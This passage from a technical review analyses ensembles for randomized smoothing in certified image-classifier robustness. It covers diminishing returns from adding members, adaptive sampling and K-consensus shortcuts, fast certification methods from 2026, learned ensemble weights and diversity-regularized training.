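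*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) used five members throughout, so its results don't show how the gain changes with the number of members. In its timings, one network processed 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in 33 seconds, while three different five-member methods took between 162 and 171 seconds, about five times as long.

### When to stop adding members

After k members, a share 1/k of the removable variance is left. The next member therefore removes

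1/k − 1/(k + 1) = 1/(k(k + 1))

of the original amount. This is 1/12 after three members, 1/30 after five and 1/110 after ten. Each member costs the same to run, however, unless a cheaper certification procedure is available. Horváth and colleagues needed 4.12 hours on one graphics card to certify 500 images with one ResNet110, and 41.2 hours with ten.

Let G be the gain in ACR that an unlimited number of members would bring. Adding one member to an ensemble of k then raises ACR by about G/(k(k + 1)). At noise level 0.5, ensembles of ten ResNet110s gained 0.113 with Gaussian training, 0.048 with consistency training and 0.023 with SmoothAdv. If these are 90% of the possible gains, G is about 0.126, 0.053 and 0.026. The last three columns of the table give the expected increase in ACR from one more member.

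| Members so far | Hours to certify 500 images | Removable variance left | Gaussian | Consistency | SmoothAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 100% | 0.063 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 33% | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 20.6 | 20% | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 41.2 | 10% | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |

With Gaussian training, it can still make sense to add members beyond three. Two more would increase ACR by about 0.017, or nearly 3%, and take 8.2 extra hours per 500 images. With consistency training, they would increase ACR by 0.007, or about 1%, for the same extra time.

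Going from five members to ten doubles the certification time and raises the ACR by about 2% for the Gaussian ensemble and 0.7% for the consistency ensemble. The 0.7% gain would be hard to confirm on 500 images. An eleventh member would add at most 0.001 to the ACR. Even with unlimited members, the Gaussian ensemble would reach an ACR of only about 0.66, which is below that of a single consistency-trained network.

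Training happens only once, but the time it takes also matters when choosing the number of members. On the same hardware, training one ResNet110 takes as long as using it to certify about 210 images with Gaussian training, 400 with consistency training and 3,300 with SmoothAdv. On ImageNet at noise level 1.0, going from three consistency-trained members to ten would take almost 2,400 card-hours of training and, if the rule holds, raise ACR from 1.108 to about 1.14.

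If v is the smallest increase in ACR that justifies another member, a user can stop adding members once G/(k(k + 1)) is less than v, which happens when k is roughly √(G/v). With v = 0.005, the ResNet110 ensembles above would have five members for Gaussian training, three for consistency training and two for SmoothAdv. A training method with four times the possible gain therefore justifies only about twice as many members.

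A user can estimate G, the possible gain, by training only two networks. A pair achieves half of G, so G is twice the difference between the pair's ACR and the average ACR of its two members. In the four ImageNet series with similar members, the predicted increases in ACR from adding a third network were 0.008, 0.017, 0.027 and 0.031, and the actual increases were 0.007, 0.017, 0.022 and 0.024. The estimate is less useful when the gain is small. A typical SmoothAdv pair would gain about 0.013 at noise level 0.5, so differences of a few thousandths between seeds could change the estimated number of members to use by one or more.

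## Comparisons at equal cost, and cheaper certification

The extra computation that an ensemble needs could instead be used for more noisy copies or a larger network. Horváth and colleagues tested both alternatives. The ensemble usually did better, but its advantage was much smaller with consistency training than with Gaussian training. They also proposed two ways to certify with fewer network evaluations, and work from 2026 replaces most or all of the sampling.

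### Ten members or ten times as many noisy copies

The table compares two ways of using a million network evaluations per image on CIFAR-10 at noise level 0.5. The networks are ResNet110s, and the first row gives the usual single network for reference. Certified accuracies are in percent.

| Networks × noisy copies | Gaussian: ACR | r = 1.0 | r = 1.75 | r = 2.0 | Consistency: ACR | r = 1.0 | r = 1.75 | r = 2.0 |
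|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100,000 | 0.535 | 22.0 | 6.6 | 0 | 0.708 | 36.0 | 16.4 | 0 |
| 1 × 1,000,000 | 0.552 | 22.4 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 0.752 | 36.4 | 17.8 | 14.6 |
| 10 × 100,000 | 0.648 | 29.8 | 9.6 | 0 | 0.756 | 38.6 | 19.8 | 0 |

With Gaussian training, adding nine members raises ACR by 0.113, while adding 900,000 noisy copies raises it by 0.017. With consistency training, the two options give nearly the same ACR, 0.756 and 0.752.

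The near tie comes almost entirely from radii too large to certify with 100,000 copies. The largest certifiable radius is 1.91 with 100,000 copies and 2.17 with a million. About 14% of images gain most of that extra 0.27, which adds nearly 0.04 to ACR and accounts for most of the single network's improvement. Below 1.91, the ensemble is ahead at every radius in the paper's table. Capping the single network's radii at 1.91 as well lowers its ACR to about 0.715, against 0.756 for the ensemble.

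Buying samples is also a poor way to reach a radius of 2.0. One consistency-trained network at noise level 1.0 certifies 17.4% of images at that radius with only 100,000 copies, compared with 14.6% for the million copies at noise level 0.5. (The noisier network is less accurate at small radii, so it doesn't suit a user who needs both.)

On ImageNet at noise level 1.0, the budget was 300,000 evaluations per image. Using the whole budget on noisy copies raised the ACR of one consistency-trained ResNet50 from 1.022 to 1.060, while three networks with 100,000 copies each reached 1.108. The single network again gained mainly at radii above the old cap, with 11.4% of images certified at radius 4.0. At radius 2.0, its certified accuracy rose only from 24.4% to 24.6%, compared with 28.6% for the ensemble.

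Horváth and colleagues did not try splitting the budget between members and samples. For consistency training on CIFAR-10, three members with 333,000 copies each would probably do better than either extreme. By the 1 − 1/k rule, three members should provide about 0.036 of the ensemble's 0.048 gain, and the higher cap of 2.05 should add another 0.02 or so, for an ACR of about 0.77. The same estimate for Gaussian training gives 0.63, so ten members remain the better choice there.

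### Several small networks or one large one

Horváth and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, three ResNet20s are enough to beat one ResNet110 under Gaussian training, and five are enough under consistency training. A ResNet20 has about 272,000 parameters and a ResNet110 about 1.73 million, so three ResNet20s have 47% of the larger network's parameters and five have 79%.

In the Gaussian comparison at noise level 0.25, three ResNet20s have an ACR of 0.486 against 0.450 for the ResNet110, and they certify more images at every listed radius. This is partly because the extra depth hardly helps, since a single ResNet20 already reaches 0.434. At noise level 1.0, a single ResNet20 beats the ResNet110 by 0.538 to 0.532.

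For consistency training, "outperform" is too strong at two of the three noise levels. Five ResNet20s have an ACR of 0.547 against 0.546 for the ResNet110 at noise level 0.25, and 0.779 against 0.778 at 1.0. The difference is visible only at 0.5, where the ACRs are 0.723 and 0.708. The five networks in the 0.25 comparison are also the top-ranked of fifty, and an average group of five reached 0.5445, slightly below the ResNet110. The top-ranked five classify 73.0% of images correctly at radius 0, compared with 75.6% for the ResNet110.

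Parameter counts also understate the relative running time of the small networks. A ResNet110 has 6.35 times as many parameters as a ResNet20 but takes only 5 times as long to certify 500 images (4.12 hours against 0.825), so five ResNet20s take as long as one ResNet110. The next table groups base classifiers by certification time on one graphics card and also lists the time needed to train all their members.

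| Base classifier | Training, hours | Certifying 500 images, hours | ACR, σ_ε = 0.25 | σ_ε = 0.5 | σ_ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ResNet110, Gaussian | 1.7 | 4.1 | 0.450 | 0.535 | 0.532 |
| 5 ResNet20, Gaussian | 2.0 | 4.1 | 0.500 | 0.615 | 0.590 |
| 1 ResNet110, consistency | 3.3 | 4.1 | 0.546 | 0.708 | 0.778 |
| 5 ResNet20, consistency | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.547 | 0.723 | 0.779 |
| 1 ResNet110, SmoothAdv | 103 (27.5 at σ_ε = 0.5 and 1.0) | 4.1 | 0.527 | 0.707 | 0.844 |
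| 10 ResNet110, Gaussian | 17.4 | 41 | 0.541 | 0.648 | 0.607 |
| 50 ResNet20, Gaussian | 20 | 41 | 0.517 | 0.630 | 0.597 |
| 10 ResNet110, consistency | 33 | 41 | 0.583 | 0.756 | 0.809 |
| 50 ResNet20, consistency | 39 | 41 | 0.551 | 0.729 | 0.788 |

Small ensemble members are the better choice only when certification time is short. Given 41 hours, ten ResNet110s beat fifty ResNet20s in all six comparisons.

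Changing the training method takes even less compute. Training one ResNet110 with consistency training instead of Gaussian training takes 1.6 more hours and adds no compute to certification. The resulting network has a higher ACR than an ensemble of ten Gaussian-trained ones at every noise level. SmoothAdv is worth its long training only at noise level 1.0, where a single network reaches an ACR of 0.844. An ensemble of ten consistency-trained networks takes slightly longer to train and ten times as much compute to certify, but reaches only 0.809.

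### Adaptive sampling for a radius fixed in advance

CERTIFY uses the same 100,000 copies for every image, even when a few hundred would be enough. Horváth and colleagues' alternative, CERTIFYADP, applies when the user has already chosen the required radius r and only wants to know whether an image can be certified at that radius.

1. Choose the candidate class from 100 noisy copies, as in CERTIFY.
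2. Draw a fresh batch of copies, starting with a small one, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A. If the corresponding radius is at least r, return the candidate as certified.
4. Compute an upper confidence bound on p_A. If even that gives a radius below r, abstain, because more samples are very unlikely to help.
5. Otherwise discard the batch and go back to step 2 with a much larger one. Abstain if the last batch does not settle the question.

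Most experiments use four batches, of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies. Each batch adds another chance of getting a lower bound that is too high, so four tests at an error rate of 0.1% could together have an error rate of 0.4%. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the permitted error α equally among the s batches. Each lower bound must then hold with confidence 1 − α/s, which keeps the chance that any of them fails to at most α.

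The upper bounds have a separate error budget β, divided among the first s − 1 batches. A mistake in these bounds makes the algorithm fail to certify an image it could have certified, but never produces a false certificate.

The stricter confidence level lowers the largest radius a batch can certify. To match the largest radius that CERTIFY can give with n copies, the last of s batches needs n(1 − log_α s) copies. For n = 100,000, α = 0.001 and s = 4, that is about 120,000.

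Suppose r and σ_ε are both 0.25, so p_A must be at least Φ(1), or 84.1%. With α and β both at 0.001, the algorithm certifies the image after the first 100 copies if at least 96 of them vote for the candidate, and abstains if at most 70 do. It goes on to a second batch only if the count is from 71 to 95.

For one Gaussian-trained ResNet110 in this setting, the first batch was enough for 75.4% of the images. Only 3.0% needed the last batch, but they accounted for four fifths of all copies. The average was about 4,900 copies per image, 20 times fewer than with CERTIFY, and certified accuracy stayed at 60.0%. With consistency training, which leaves fewer difficult images, the average was 34 times lower than with CERTIFY.

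The savings are smaller when r is large relative to the noise level. At r = 0.75 and the same noise level, p_A must be at least 99.87%, and even 1,000 unanimous votes are too few to prove that. The first two batches can therefore only reject images, and the savings fall to a factor of 5.9 for Gaussian training and 5.3 for consistency training. For an ImageNet ensemble of three, the factor ranged from 43 at radius 0.5 and noise level 0.25 to 3.1 at radius 3.5 and noise level 1.0, where only the last batch can certify images.

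For ensembles of ten ResNet110s, adaptive sampling alone reduced the number of copies at r = 0.25 by a factor of 30 with Gaussian training and 67 with consistency training. A second run with consistency training, which also used the shortcut described next, gave a factor of 55. Most of the difference comes from one image, since three of the 500 images reached the last batch in the first run and four in the second. The largest speed-ups in the paper are therefore rather imprecise.

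CERTIFYADP only tests whether an image can be certified at a single radius. It doesn't measure how large a radius could be certified, so it cannot replace CERTIFY for computing ACR.

### Stopping when the first members agree

K-consensus avoids running every ensemble member on every noisy copy of the input. Horváth and colleagues rank the members by their accuracy on noisy held-out images. For each noisy copy, they run the first K members, and if all K predict the same class, that class is the ensemble's vote. If the members disagree, they run the rest and combine all the members' predictions by soft voting.

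The guarantee still holds because this procedure assigns one class to every input. But the procedure is a slightly different base classifier from the full ensemble, since the members that did not run might have changed the first K members' prediction. The certificate therefore applies to the smoothed version of the shortened ensemble, and a user must apply the same procedure when predicting.

The next table gives results for consistency-trained ensembles at noise level 0.25. The average number of networks per copy is the ensemble size divided by the measured speed-up.

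| Ensemble | K | ACR | Speed-up | Average networks per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ResNet110 | 2 | 0.576 | 3.25 | 3.1 |
| 10 ResNet110 | 3 | 0.581 | 2.29 | 4.4 |
| 10 ResNet110 | 5 | 0.583 | 1.59 | 6.3 |
| 10 ResNet110 | all | 0.583 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 50 ResNet20 | 2 | 0.544 | 6.50 | 7.7 |
| 50 ResNet20 | 5 | 0.550 | 2.99 | 16.7 |
| 50 ResNet20 | 10 | 0.551 | 2.01 | 24.9 |
| 50 ResNet20 | all | 0.551 | 1.00 | 50 |

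With K = 5, the ensemble of ten keeps its full ACR and runs 1.59 times as fast, because the first five members agreed on 74% of noisy copies and the other five could be skipped on those. The speedup could not have exceeded a factor of two, since the first five members run on every copy.

A smaller ensemble often saves as much compute as K-consensus. Three ResNet20s without K-consensus also have an ACR of 0.544, and running them takes less than half the compute of running fifty with K = 2. The user also has to train only three networks instead of fifty. For the ResNet110s, the 1 − 1/k rule predicts an ACR of about 0.573 for three networks without K-consensus, close to the 0.576 that K = 2 achieves with almost the same compute. K-consensus is most useful to someone who already has a large ensemble and wants to keep all of its ACR.

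K-consensus aggregation works well with adaptive sampling at large radii, because only images with a very high p_A reach the large batches there, and the members usually agree on those images. At r = 0.75, adding K-consensus with K = 5 increased the consistency ensemble's speed-up from 5.8 to 10.1. At r = 0.25, it made no measurable difference.

In the paper's table for the consistency ensembles, two columns appear to be swapped in the four rows at noise level 1.0. At radius 1.75, for example, the table lists an 89.1-fold reduction in samples and a 19.02% share of copies that needed only K members. The share of images finishing in each batch implies a 19.02-fold reduction, so 89.1% must be the share of copies that needed only K members. The correct sample reductions in those rows are between 19-fold and 20.3-fold.

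### What an ensemble costs once both use the shortcuts

Horváth and colleagues point out that an ensemble of ten with both shortcuts takes less time to certify than a single network with ordinary CERTIFY. At r = 0.25 with consistency training, certifying 500 images takes 37 minutes for the ensemble and just over four hours for the single network. At r = 0.75, the two take almost exactly the same time.

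That comparison uses the shortcuts only for the ensemble, but a single network can use adaptive sampling too. The comparison below is fairer and uses the paper's measurements at noise level 0.25. Times are in minutes per 500 images.

| Training, target radius | One network: certified accuracy | Time | Ten networks: certified accuracy | Time | Ratio of times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 0.25 | 60.0 | 12 | 70.6 | 76 | 6.5 |
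| Gaussian, 0.75 | 30.2 | 41 | 42.0 | 222 | 5.5 |
| Consistency, 0.25 | 66.0 | 7 | 70.4 | 37 | 5.2 |
| Consistency, 0.75 | 46.4 | 46 | 52.0 | 246 | 5.4 |

The ensemble still takes five to six times as long as the single network, but the absolute time is now modest. At r = 0.25 with consistency training, it certifies an image in 4.4 seconds, which is 3.6 seconds longer than the single network, and its certified accuracy is 4.4 points higher. Whether that gain is worth the extra time depends on how often the system must certify. A network with several output heads on shared layers could lower the ratio further.

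### Certification in 2026

Ordinary sampling remains slow on current hardware. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) timed it with 100,000 copies per image. On a data-centre graphics card, a single ResNet110 took 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, and a vision transformer took 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and other devices, the ResNet110 took 92 seconds.

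Better statistics can shorten certification without weakening the guarantee. A confidence sequence is a bound that holds at every sample count at once, so sampling can stop at any point and no batch is wasted. V. Voracek introduced confidence sequences to randomized smoothing in 2024. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, one version reduced the time per image to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, with certified accuracy within 0.6 points of ordinary sampling. The method uses only votes, so it works for both ensembles and single networks. It reduces certification time for both and leaves the ratio between them roughly unchanged.

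Lin and colleagues' own method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, runs the network once on the clean image instead of on noisy copies. It treats the network's internal features as linear around that image, so that Gaussian input noise becomes Gaussian variation in the class scores. It also allows for uncertainty in the last layer's weights. It approximates the resulting class probabilities by a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to one. Drawing 100,000 samples from that distribution is quick, and the share in which a class comes top replaces the vote count in the Clopper–Pearson bound. The method takes 0.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet.

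The reported accuracies are too high to be certificates of the smoothed classifier. For a ResNet110 trained without noise on CIFAR-10, the method's reported certified accuracy at noise level 0.5 is 85.4% at radius 0 and 75.2% at radius 1.0. Direct sampling of a network trained the same way gives 8.4% and 0%. Direct sampling with 100,000 noisy copies of each image estimates p_A very closely, so a correct lower bound could not be far above that estimate on most images. The Clopper–Pearson bound in this method covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution. Neither this bound nor the paper's theorem covers the error from treating the network as linear over noise vectors with a typical length of 28. The theorem bounds only the error from the later step, which goes from Gaussian scores to the Dirichlet distribution.

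The same comparison lists an ensemble in the style of Horváth and colleagues with 48.4% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, seven points above the single noise-trained network and 33 points below Laplace-bridged smoothing. The 33-point gap is not evidence against ensembles, because the Laplace-bridged figure lacks a valid bound on p_A. The ensemble's listed time of 9.2 seconds is also not a reliable measure of the compute it needs, because full ensemble sampling cannot be faster than the single network's 9.8 seconds on equal terms.

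Two other methods from 2026 still come with a proof, but they prove a different guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the certificate with a test that needs little compute, such as checking whether the network's top score on one noisy copy of the input exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set on unlabelled calibration images to limit how often the test approves an input whose prediction an attacker has flipped. That limit is 5%, averaged over future inputs, so the rate could be much higher for some kinds of image, whereas CERTIFY's 0.1% error rate applies to each input separately.

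On ImageNet at radius 0.14 and noise level 0.5, ordinary smoothing with 2,000 noisy copies of each image certified 70% of inputs. The quick test alone approved 56% and needed 51 network evaluations per image, 50 of them to choose the class. Running full certification on the inputs that the test rejected raised the share to 72%, but it also raised the average to 829 evaluations per image, only 2.4 times fewer than ordinary smoothing. Using an ensemble of k networks as the base classifier would multiply all of these evaluation counts by k.

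In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) remove that factor from everyday use. They run ordinary sampling on the training images and record the share of votes for each class. They then train a copy of the base classifier, the surrogate, to predict those shares from the clean image alone. On separate calibration images, they measure how far the surrogate overestimates p_A and choose a safety margin δ that covers nearly all of those errors. For a new image with predicted top-class probability q, the radius is σ_ε·Φ⁻¹(q − δ), provided q − δ is above one half.

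Park and colleagues report certified accuracy within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling, using one network evaluation instead of up to 10,000. The computation saved exceeds that used in preparation after about 100,000 images. The safety margin δ also limits the radius, because q cannot exceed 1. For instance, a δ of 0.02 would cap the radius at 2.05σ_ε, below the 3.81σ_ε that CERTIFY allows with 100,000 copies.

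The guarantee holds with the stated probability for images drawn at random from the same source as the calibration images, which excludes images an attacker has altered. The proof shows that the smoothed classifier's prediction stays the same near a clean image, but a deployed system would return the surrogate's prediction, which an attacker may be able to change even where the smoothed classifier's would not change. CERTIFY avoids this problem because it samples the smoothed classifier at each input image.

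For users who accept those terms, an ensemble could supply the vote shares for training the surrogate. Sampling during preparation would take k times as much compute, but the deployed surrogate could be the size of a single network. The break-even point would stay near 100,000 images, because the sampling that the surrogate replaces would also have taken k times as much compute. The benefit would depend on how well one network can predict an ensemble's p_A, since larger errors require a larger δ. On images whose p_A is already high, a δ of a few hundredths could cancel the gain from ensembling.

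## Other groups' theories and experiments on weights and diversity

Horváth and colleagues gave every member the same weight and relied on random seeds to make the members differ. Other groups learned the weights from data, trained the members to differ in how noise affects them, or built several members on shared layers. Learned weights have helped little when the networks were of similar quality. Training the members together has helped more, especially at high noise levels, but the published results do not show how much of the gain comes from diversity and how much from better individual members.

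### Averaging before or after smoothing

Liu, Feng and colleagues call their 2020 method smoothed weighted ensembling, or SWEEN. It takes a weighted average of the members' class probabilities. They argue that this suits randomized smoothing because the order of averaging and smoothing makes no difference. If fˡ(x) now stands for the class probabilities of member l, and the weights w_l add up to one, then

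E[Σ w_l·fˡ(x + ε)] = Σ w_l·E[fˡ(x + ε)].

The identity is correct, but it applies to probabilities averaged over the noise, whereas CERTIFY counts votes. An ensemble would not improve a certificate based on the averaged probabilities, because on any image the ensemble's averaged probability for class A is a weighted average of its members' probabilities and cannot exceed the highest of them.

Nor could the ensemble do better on ACR by combining members that are good at different images. The radius σ_ε·Φ⁻¹(p), counted as zero when p is below one half, is a convex function of p. By Jensen's inequality, the ensemble's radius on each image is at most the weighted average of its members' radii, so its ACR is at most the weighted average of theirs. (The full formula, which also uses the runner-up's probability, allows an exception. If two members give three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.1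 and 0.5, 0.1, 0.4, averaging them raises the radius from 0.13σ_ε to 0.34σ_ε.)

Averaging the scores before choosing a class avoids this limit. Suppose two members each vote for A on 70% of noisy copies, and their margins are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.4. The average of the two margins has 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 70% of the variance of either one, so the ensemble votes for A on Φ(0.524/√0.7) = 73.5% of copies. The last column of the table gives the true distance to the decision boundary when the margins are also linear in the input.

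| Base for the certificate | p_A | Certified radius | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 70% | 0.524σ_ε | 0.524σ_ε |
| Average of the two vote shares | 70% | 0.524σ_ε | 0.627σ_ε |
| Votes of the averaged scores | 73.5% | 0.627σ_ε | 0.627σ_ε |

Averaging the vote shares and averaging the scores move the boundary equally far from the image. The average of the two vote shares falls to one half exactly where the two margins add up to zero, which is also where the averaged scores change class. But a certificate that uses only p_A reflects this gain only if p_A rises, as it does when the scores are averaged first.

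In their experiments, Liu, Feng and colleagues averaged the members' outputs first, then certified every ensemble with Cohen and colleagues' algorithms, using 100,000 noisy copies of each image and α = 0.001. SWEEN therefore gives certificates for individual images, although its theorems concern averages over the data.

Other fixed combining rules, such as a majority vote, are just as sound. The geometric mean of the members' probabilities always picks the same class as soft voting on raw scores, because a log-probability is a raw score minus a quantity that is the same for all classes.

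Combining members after certifying each of them is riskier. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) shows that the usual certificates for cascades are unsound. A cascade returns the prediction of the first member that can certify the input. If the first member certifies x as class A, it may still predict A at a nearby point but fail to certify that prediction, and the next member may then certify class B. The cascade's answer changes even though both members' certificates are correct.

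### Learned weights

Liu, Feng and colleagues fitted SWEEN's weights on CIFAR-10 with the trained networks frozen. They chose the weights that minimized cross-entropy loss on noisy copies of 2,000 training images they had set aside. This problem is convex, with one unknown per member, and took about 90 seconds to solve.

Besides the Gaussian-trained ensembles described earlier, they tested ensembles of networks trained with MACER. The table gives ACRs for the same two combinations (the three small networks and all six networks). The last column is for Zhai and colleagues' own ResNet110.

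| Noise level | Best of the three | Three members | Best of the six | Six members | Zhai's ResNet110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.529 | 0.558 | 0.540 | 0.578 | 0.556 |
| 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.727 | 0.701 | 0.751 | 0.726 |
| 1.0 | 0.793 | 0.796 | 0.793 | 0.816 | 0.792 |

An ensemble of three MACER-trained networks gained 5.5% and 6.1% over its best member at the two lower noise levels, about half the gain with Gaussian training, but only 0.4% at the highest. This fits the pattern Horváth and colleagues found for consistency training and SmoothAdv. The three small networks matched the ResNet110 with 33.9 hours of training instead of 49.4, and with 35% less arithmetic per noisy copy.

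Liu, Feng and colleagues also attacked the Gaussian-trained ensemble of three at noise level 0.5 with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. At radius 1.0, the ensemble classified 39.9% of images correctly under attack, against 37.0% for its best member. This 2.9-point gain is smaller than the 4.7-point gain in certified accuracy. At radius 0.5, the gains were 1.6 points under attack and 5.0 points in certified accuracy. Attacks can miss adversarial examples, so the accuracies under attack overstate robustness, but they suggest that part of the certified gain comes from a tighter bound rather than a more robust classifier.

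The SWEEN experiments include no ensemble with equal weights, so they cannot show how much the learned weights contributed. *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports results for both equal and learned weights, using ensembles of three ResNet110s on CIFAR-10. Equal weights did better at six of nine radii with Gaussian training and at eight of nine with SmoothAdv. Some of the SmoothAdv differences exceed two points, which seems too large for the weights alone to explain, so the two ensembles may not have used the same networks. Still, the result agrees with Horváth and colleagues' test, in which learned weights did slightly worse than equal ones.

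The variance model predicts when weights will matter. Suppose two members' margins vary equally under noise, and on some image the second member's radius is 90% of the first's. The table gives the ensemble's radius as a multiple of the first member's.

| Correlation under noise | Equal weights | Best weights | Radius with best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.135 | 56% and 44% | 1.139 |
| 0.82 | 0.996 | 77% and 23% | 1.010 |

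At a correlation of 0.4, equal weights are almost as good as the best ones. At 0.82, the value measured for ResNet20s, equal weights make the ensemble slightly worse than its better member. The best weights are then very unequal and raise the radius by only 1%. If the second member's radius were below 82% of the first's, it would be best to leave the second member out. So weights matter most when members are alike but unequal in quality, and in that case an ensemble helps little even with the best weights.

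Differences in scale between members are another reason to adjust weights. Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019), in *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, point out that multiplying a network's scores by a constant enlarges its margin without making it more robust. They therefore normalize the margins before choosing weights. (Their certificates come from linear bounds on the networks, not from noise.)

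Yang and colleagues derive a similar correction for binary classification with two members that have the same guaranteed radius. Each member's best weight is proportional to the other's margin, so the more confident member gets less weight. Because the radii are equal, the member with the larger margin must also have the steeper margin, and it would dominate an equally weighted average.

Liu, Hoang and colleagues' 2023 method sets the weights separately for each image. This can make use of differences that a single set of weights averages out, but it complicates the certificate, which covers only the ensemble defined by the weights computed for the original image. Recomputing the weights for an attacker's altered image would produce a different ensemble. To keep the guarantee, the weights would have to stay constant throughout the certified region, the same condition that *Dual Randomized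 Smoothing* places on a variable noise level.

Learned weights do offer a convenient order for running the members. Liu, Feng and colleagues start with the member that has the largest weight and stop once the leading class is clearly ahead. For six Gaussian-trained networks at noise level 0.25, this cut the evaluations per image from 600,600 to 246,981 and lowered ACR from 0.560 to 0.547. At noise level 1.0, it reduced the evaluations by only 28%, but ACR fell by 0.002.

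### Gradient diversity and confidence margins

Yang and colleagues approach ensembles through gradients instead of variances. Let m be the ensemble's average margin over a rival class at x, ḡ the gradient of that margin, and β a limit on how fast the gradient of any output can change from point to point. With equal weights, the ensemble keeps its prediction under every perturbation shorter than r if, for every rival class,

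‖ḡ‖ ≤ m/r − βr.

It can do so only if

‖ḡ‖ ≤ m/r + βr.

The first condition is sufficient and the second is necessary. Both follow from a Taylor expansion around x, in which the βr terms account for curvature. Both are easier to meet when margins are large and the members' gradients point in different directions. If the members are linear, β is zero and both conditions reduce to r ≤ m/‖ḡ‖, the radius from the gradient interpretation of the variance model.

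The agreement extends to the size of the gain. Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the radius of two members that are each robust up to r and whose gradients meet at an angle θ. For equal margins and negligible curvature, the bound is

R = r / √((1 + cos θ)/2).

This is the variance model's factor for two members, with cos θ in place of ζ_p. The gain is 41% for perpendicular gradients, 20% for a cosine of 0.4 and 5% for a cosine of 0.82.

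Curvature limits what the theory can prove, however. An ordinary network can have a very large β, so Yang and colleagues apply the conditions to class probabilities averaged over the noise, for which they prove that β is at most 2/σ_ε². Since m is at most 1, the sufficient condition then cannot hold for a radius above 0.71σ_ε, even if the gradient is zero. The necessary condition is always met above 0.4σ_ε, because a margin smoothed in this way cannot be steeper than about 0.8/σ_ε. The two conditions therefore cannot determine whether an ensemble is robust at radii above 0.71σ_ε, whereas CERTIFY can return radii up to 3.81σ_ε.

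The proof that two members beat one is limited in the same way. At a cosine of 0.82, it applies only to radii below about 0.11σ_ε. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions become coarse at large radii and rely on experiments there. They also prove that merging two ensembles enlarges the radius if the sufficient condition holds for both and their gradients are not parallel, but the proof does not give the size of the gain.

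Using the conditions directly as a certificate would require a precise estimate of the smoothed gradient, and the number of samples needed for that grows with the number of pixels. Yang and colleagues instead average the members first and then count the ensemble's votes, a procedure they call Ensemble-before-Smoothing. They use the vote share to approximate the averaged probability. In the two-member example above, the vote share is more useful than the averaged probability because it rises when the members differ.

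### Training members to differ

Yang and colleagues turned the two conditions into a training method, diversity-regularized training (DRT), which adds two terms to the loss for every pair of members. The first term is the length of the sum of their margin gradients. The second falls as their margins over their runner-up classes grow. DRT computes both terms on noisy copies and applies them only when both members classify the copy correctly.

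The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for single ResNet110s and for equally weighted ensembles of three. Each figure is the highest accuracy across three noise levels at that radius.

| Base classifier | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, one network | 78.9 | 47.4 | 23.1 | 13.6 | 7.3 |
| Gaussian, three | 80.8 | 53.6 | 29.2 | 15.9 | 8.9 |
| Gaussian with DRT, three | 81.5 | 57.9 | 34.2 | 24.9 | 16.4 |
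| SmoothAdv, one network | 68.9 | 54.4 | 34.8 | 21.9 | 15.7 |
| SmoothAdv, three | 71.8 | 57.8 | 36.2 | 24.2 | 16.0 |
| SmoothAdv with DRT, three | 72.6 | 60.2 | 39.5 | 30.3 | 20.3 |

DRT improves on plain averaging at every radius here, and by the most at large radii. With Gaussian training, an ensemble of three DRT members certifies as many images at radius 1.5 as an ensemble of three ordinary members does at about 1.1, so the radius is roughly 35% larger. The increase is about the same at radius 2.0.

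Greater diversity could explain an increase of that size only if the correlation between members fell drastically, from 0.82 to about 0.2 in the two-class variance model. A simpler explanation could account for part of the gain. The sum of two gradients becomes shorter when they point in different directions, but also when either of them shrinks, so the gradient term makes each member flatter. The margin term makes each member more confident. Either change could enlarge a single network's radius without any diversity.

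Yang and colleagues adapted two earlier penalties for similarity, designed to resist known attacks, and found that they gave certified accuracies 6 to 10 points lower than DRT's at large radii. They also removed DRT's terms one at a time and found that the gradient term mattered more at large radii.

On ImageNet, DRT improves robustness but lowers accuracy. With Gaussian training, three DRT members certified 24.2% of images at radius 2.0, against 21.6% for three ordinary ones. At radius 0, the DRT ensemble's accuracy was 52.2%, compared with 58.2% for the ordinary ensemble and 57.2% for a single network. The pattern was the same with SmoothAdv training, where accuracy at radius 0 fell by 5.4 points.

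Yang and colleagues describe the gains from plain averaging as marginal, usually below two percentage points. That is true of their ImageNet results, but on CIFAR-10 plain averaging gained more than two points in 10 of 18 comparisons, and as many as 6.2 with Gaussian training at radius 0.5. The CIFAR-10 gains are in line with what Horváth and colleagues found.

The rule for combining members mattered very little. Besides averaging the members, Yang and colleagues tried using only the prediction of the member with the widest gap between its top two classes. Their theory predicts that this rule does better than averaging when the same perturbations fool most members, and worse when they do not. With three members on CIFAR-10, however, the two rules never differed by more than 0.4 points, with or without DRT.

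### Several heads on one network

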